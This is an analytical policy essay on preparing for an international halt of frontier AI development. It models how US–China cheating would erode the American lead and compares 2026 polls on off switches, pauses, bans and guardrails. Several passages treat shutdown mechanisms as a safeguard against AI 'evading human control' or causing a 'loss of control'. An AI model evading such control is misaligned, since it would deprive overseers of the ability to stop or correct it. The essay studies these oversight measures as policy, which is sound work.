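Some opponents argue that even an agreement to prepare for a halt would help China. They say China is behind, so it would gain from anything that held back the leader. China might also cheat, and its training runs might stay secret for a long time, whereas an American company would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees. Inspectors could also steal secrets long before any halt began.

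Supporters answer that verification is meant to catch hidden training, and that the United States wouldn't have to stop unless it could see that China had stopped too. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will do the same.

Simple arithmetic helps show when the opponents are right. If both countries normally improve their models at the same speed, the American lead can be measured in months of progress at that speed. The table shows the lead after one year, starting from either Finke's estimate of around seven months or Trump's minimum of a year.

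| What happens during the year | Lead if it starts at 7 months | Lead if it starts at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States halves its speed | 1 month | 6 months |
| Only the United States halts | China leads by 5 months | None |
| Both halve their speed | 7 months | 12 months |
| Both halt | 7 months | 12 months |
| Both may train up to today's best American model, but no further | None | None |
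| Both agree to halt, but China cheats for 3 months before the United States finds out and resumes | 4 months | 9 months |

A joint halt that both countries observed would favour the United States by preserving its lead, which is close to what the Global Times complained about. A ceiling at the level of today's best American model would favour China, because Chinese companies could catch up to it. MIRI's draft treaty avoids most of this problem by setting its limit below what companies in both countries have already reached.

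The United States loses a month of its lead for every month that cheating goes unnoticed. If the two countries agreed to halt before they had a chip register, they might need four months to find the smaller clusters, and cheating in that time could erase more than half of a seven-month lead. A president who cared only about the race would have good reason to want the register ready before a halt.

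The figures are rough. Chinese companies may partly depend on copying American models, in which case they would slow down when the Americans did. Trump offered no evidence for his estimate of the lead, but if it is right, the United States could halve its speed for a year on its own and still be six months ahead, so he has less to fear from a slowdown than he suggests.

Even with verification, inspectors could leak secrets, and that risk would begin during the preparation, when inspections start. Verification also works only if the host country lets the inspectors in. Under MIRI's draft treaty, China could veto a surprise inspection of a Chinese site. The United States could respond by resuming training, but by then it might have lost part of its lead.

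### What the White House was willing to accept

Amodei's plan provides the most direct test, because he proposed monitoring and a slower pace to the same administration at the same time. Seventeen days later, Trump signed an accord that included a weaker version of the monitoring. He refused to slow down, and he agreed to talk to China but not to open American laboratories to it. It was therefore easier to persuade the administration to monitor AI than to slow it down.

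The accord and the summit might have happened without the essay, which is a flaw in the test. The talks with China were under way by 21 September, and the June order shows that the White House had already accepted voluntary testing.

The result also only weakly supports halt preparedness. Every monitoring measure the White House accepted for American companies was voluntary, and it still shortened the June order's review period after companies complained of delays. It was much more willing to impose mandatory measures against China. It recommended location checks for exported chips in 2025 and restricted remote access to chips in November 2026. These steps fit the national security argument but would do little to help stop a training run in the United States.

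Trump also has less reason than most presidents to want a formal power to halt AI. His administration shut down Anthropic's newest models without a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require it to follow a procedure when acting against an imminent catastrophe, so he might see such preparation as a limit on power he already has.

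## What polls show about shutdown powers and pauses

Trump can't run for president again, but most members of the new Congress can run for re-election, so they have more reason to care what the public thinks. In 2026 polls, Americans supported ways of shutting down AI systems by wider margins than they supported a pause or a ban. But the pollsters asked about kill switches, not about preparing to halt frontier development, so the polls only indirectly support the claim that preparing for a halt is politically easier than pausing now.

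No published poll seems to have asked the same people both whether governments should build the means to halt AI and whether they should pause it now. Two polls came fairly close, each asking its respondents about both shutting down AI systems and restricting their development.

### Support for shutting AI down

The highest figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute sponsored the survey and favours stricter AI rules. In the survey, 86 percent agreed there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Such a switch is much closer to a kill switch than to MIRI's off switch. The institute acknowledges in its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), that the question didn't specify a mechanism. The question also left out who would control the switch,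 what it would cost, and whether anyone would have to stop training new models.

Pollsters had put a similar statement to 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, apparently for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter. According to the institute's *AI Principles* (2026), 83 percent agreed that powerful AI systems must have "mechanisms that allow human operators to promptly shut them down". Those operators would presumably be the AI companies.

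The polling company Verasight asked about a government power, so its question is closer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which it sponsored itself, 81 percent of 1,690 adults supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". Verasight didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to that question. It did when it asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, and 49 percent chose the government, 15 percent chose the companies and 35 percent weren't sure.

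### Support for pauses and bans

Days after Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the left-leaning pollster Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters. Sixty-eight percent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and 25 percent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

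Within a week, the research firm Public First found less support for a pause. It polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The table compares these results with those from the questions about shutdown.

| Pollster or sponsor, 2026 | Question in brief | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Democrats in support | Republicans in support |
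|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% | 88% | 83% |
| Future of Life Institute, February | Operators can shut AI down | 83% | 3% | 14% | Not given | Not given |
| Verasight, June | Government can block a risky release | 81% | 19% | Not offered | Not given | Not given |
| Future of Life Institute, February | Prohibit superintelligence until safe | 69% | 9% | 24% | Not given | Not given |
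| Data for Progress, September | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% | About 7% | 72% | 63% |
| Public First for Politico, September | Pause more advanced models | 48% | 31% | 22% | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |

The wording probably explains much of the 20-point difference between the two September polls. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same six-country Politico poll, paraphrases the two options: AI was already advanced enough and further improvement should pause, or work on more powerful models should continue because humanity would benefit greatly. Politico's question therefore included a reason to oppose the pause. Data for Progress asked about a pause that would last until guardrails were in place, according to Common Dreams. Support for a pause in the Politico poll ranged from 45 to 51 percent across the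 six countries, so the American result wasn't unusual.

Polls find more support for milder measures. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent wanted the government to prioritise AI safety even if that slowed development, according to *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), a post by the advocacy group Demand Progress. Opposition to superintelligence in particular seems lower. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a late October study by Bryson Gillette found that "over half" of US voters opposed companies building it.

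In August 2023, five months after the pause letter, 72 percent of voters told YouGov and the AI Policy Institute that they preferred slowing AI development, according to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked questions too different to show a trend. Pew Research Center (2026) has for years asked the same question about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

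Some of the company leaders who rejected a pause in 2023 were calling for a slower pace by September 2026. Judging by Pew's figures, growing public concern probably wasn't the reason, unless opinion shifted sharply that summer.

### One sample, two questions

The Future of Life Institute survey has the best-matched pair of questions. The same people rated two statements on the same five-point scale, one about shutting down powerful systems and the other about the conditional prohibition on superintelligence that the institute had called for in 2025.

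Net support is the share who agree minus the share who disagree:

- Shutdown mechanisms: 83 − 3 = 80 points
- Prohibition: 69 − 9 = 60 points
- Gap: 80 − 60 = 20 points

The survey's published margin of error is 4.7 points. A simple random sample of about 435 people would have that margin, so weighting the answers to match the electorate cost the pollsters more than half of their effective sample. To get the margin for the gap, score each answer as +1 for agreeing, 0 for not being sure and −1 for disagreeing. The variance of the scores is 0.86 − 0.80² = 0.22 for shutdown and 0.78 − 0.60² = 0.42 for the prohibition. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, the margin would be

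1.96 × √((0.22 + 0.42) / 435) = 0.075, or 7.5 points.

The true margin of error is probably smaller, because people who agree with one safety measure tend to agree with others. Even if answers to the two questions were perfectly opposed, it would be less than 11 points. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty (the published figures for the prohibition add up to 102 percent), but shutdown was clearly more popular in this sample.

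Much of the gap in support comes from uncertainty rather than opposition. Support for the prohibition was 14 points lower than for the shutdown statement, but opposition was only 6 points higher. Ten percent of the sample said they weren't sure, and either advocates or opponents of a ban might persuade some of them.

The AI Policy Institute survey found a much smaller gap. Besides the off switch, it included a question on whether companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Taken literally, this restriction would stop much frontier development, but 82 percent agreed with it and only 8 percent disagreed. Its net support was 74 points, against 80 for the off switch. By the same method, the margin of error for this 6-point gap is about 7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Among Republicans, the off switch had no advantage,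 with net support of 74 points compared with 75 for the restriction.

So a restriction on development can be almost as popular as a kill switch if the question describes it as a reasonable precaution. But neither survey asked about an immediate pause.

### The ban against guardrails

The AI Policy Institute also made people choose between policies, which changed the results far more. One option was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems, lasting until research proved that more powerful ones would be safe. People chose first between the ban and no regulation, then between the ban and "regulatory guardrails", meaning compulsory safety and security measures for advanced models. The guardrails had to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control.

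| Share choosing the ban, then the alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 60% to 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% | 19% to 66% |

Respondents preferred the ban to doing nothing by 46 points, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 45. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63 percent support for the ban in the first case as a rejection of having no rules more than a demand for prohibition, which seems right. In a campaign, a pause would almost always have to compete with something milder.

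This isn't a true experiment, because the same people answered both versions and their earlier answers may have changed their later ones. The test was also unequal because the institute never asked people to choose between the off switch and guardrails, so nobody knows how many of the 86 percent would have preferred something else. The Future of Life Institute survey included a dependable off switch in a longer statement about human control, and asked people to choose between that statement and an argument that hard control rules slow progress and block useful systems. People still preferred the statement by 77 percent to 11, but it contained several other popular ideas, such as honesty about what AI can do.

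The guardrails result is still good news for people who want to offer voters something short of a ban. It's less helpful to MIRI, because a company could comply with every guardrail in the question while governments did nothing to count chips, inspect data centres or prepare for a halt.

### China, cost and the sponsor's name

Politicians who oppose a pause usually mention China, but few pollsters have tested how that affects support. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, published that December, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But a careful approach could mean almost anything, and few people would say they opposed one. Irtafax reports that in the Politico poll, almost half of Trump voters said the United States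 shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

The AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on shared safety standards, which is much less than an international halt would need. The question included supporters' arguments and the objection that an agreement might slow American companies and give foreign governments influence over them while China continued without restrictions. Overall, 55 percent were in favour and 26 percent opposed, but Republicans favoured the idea by only 49 percent to 33. It was the least popular of the 15 measures for which the institute compared support by party.

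That result fits the White House's reluctance to open American laboratories to China. But the institute didn't ask a second group the same question without the warning about China, so the warning's effect is unknown. The off-switch statement got 31 points more support, probably in part because it came with no warning.

Support for an enforced international ban can hold up after people hear arguments from both sides. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults briefings that experts from both camps had checked, then asked about a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Three-quarters were in favour, down from 81 percent in 2024, with almost no difference between the parties. Autonomous weapons are an easier target than frontier AI, however, because many voters use AI for everyday tasks.

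Verasight ran a randomised experiment on a different proposal. It told half its respondents that Bernie Sanders wanted AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told the others only that "a Senator" did. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it. That difference is about as large as its margin of error, so his name may have lowered average support by a few points or not at all. Democrats and Republicans could have reacted in opposite ways, but Verasight published a breakdown only by age.

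A pollster could test the central claim with a simple experiment, asking half the sample whether the government should build the means to halt frontier training and the other half whether it should halt that training now. Both groups would need to hear the same costs and the same argument about China.

### Agreement, knowledge and priorities

Survey respondents agree with most proposals that sound safe. The Future of Life Institute survey listed dozens of principles, including that AI development should prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value", and at least 66 percent agreed with each of the first 31. Compared with that minimum, 83 percent support for shutdown mechanisms is fairly high, while 69 percent for prohibiting superintelligence is only slightly above it. Because the habit of agreeing inflates both figures, the gap between them is more informative than either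 one.

The survey's wording also matters, because the question about prohibition closely matches the institute's own campaign statement. Question order may matter too. In the published order, the AI Policy Institute asked about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then had respondents consider a "serious risk of losing control" before asking about the off switch. The research firm Engagious (2026), which tested messages on AI risk in August, recommends a similar build-up. It suggests starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face breach and future catastrophes, and only then proposing rules, including a company kill switch. That order may be effective in a campaign, but a poll that uses it will measure how persuasive the story is as well as what people already thought.

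Many respondents know little about the subject. On 18 and 19 June, less than a week after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if "the model" was safe. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In the same survey, 43 percent thought the rules AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Support from Anthropic and OpenAI may help a proposal in Congress but make some voters suspicious of it.

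Voters may also hold an opinion without caring much about it. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. More than a quarter thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A legislator can safely ignore an 86 percent majority if hardly anyone in it will base their vote on the issue. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though its supporters' polls showed large majorities in favor of it.

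### The November 2026 elections

By November, AI did seem to be influencing votes. Crowell & Moring report that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

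It isn't clear what the mandate is for, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter worried about superintelligence and one worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer. Voters could also call any number of issues "major", whereas The Argument's poll limited them to two. The jump from 6 percent to 56 percent therefore exaggerates the change since June, although the summer's break-ins and warnings probably made AI more important to voters.

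The ballot measures are weaker evidence still, because people have plenty of reasons to dislike a data centre that are unrelated to frontier AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, when many communities were worried about energy costs and local effects. It found 49 percent against new data centres in their area, 21 percent in favour and 30 percent neutral. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about 60 percent of respondents to an AP poll published in September supported limits on new data centres and shared concerns about water supplies and electricity prices. The Republican pollster Daron Shaw, who helps run the Fox News poll, called opposing data centres "a short-term win" for politicians but said attitudes to AI regulation "remain fluid" (Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big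 Tech as greater threat* (2026)).

Concerns about electricity and land don't fully explain opposition to data centres. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between allowing a local data centre and banning it. When the data centre had no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to ban it. When its AI systems would have to follow safety and security rules, 38 percent did. Neither version mentioned electricity prices or water. Some opponents evidently cared about what the AI systems would be doing, but the rules also included job protections such as retraining, which may have won over people worried about work.

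Even voters who want to slow frontier AI can do little through local ballot measures, because a company turned away by one county can build in another. Votes on these measures also don't show whether people would support letting the federal government order a halt, or letting Chinese inspectors check that American companies had obeyed it.
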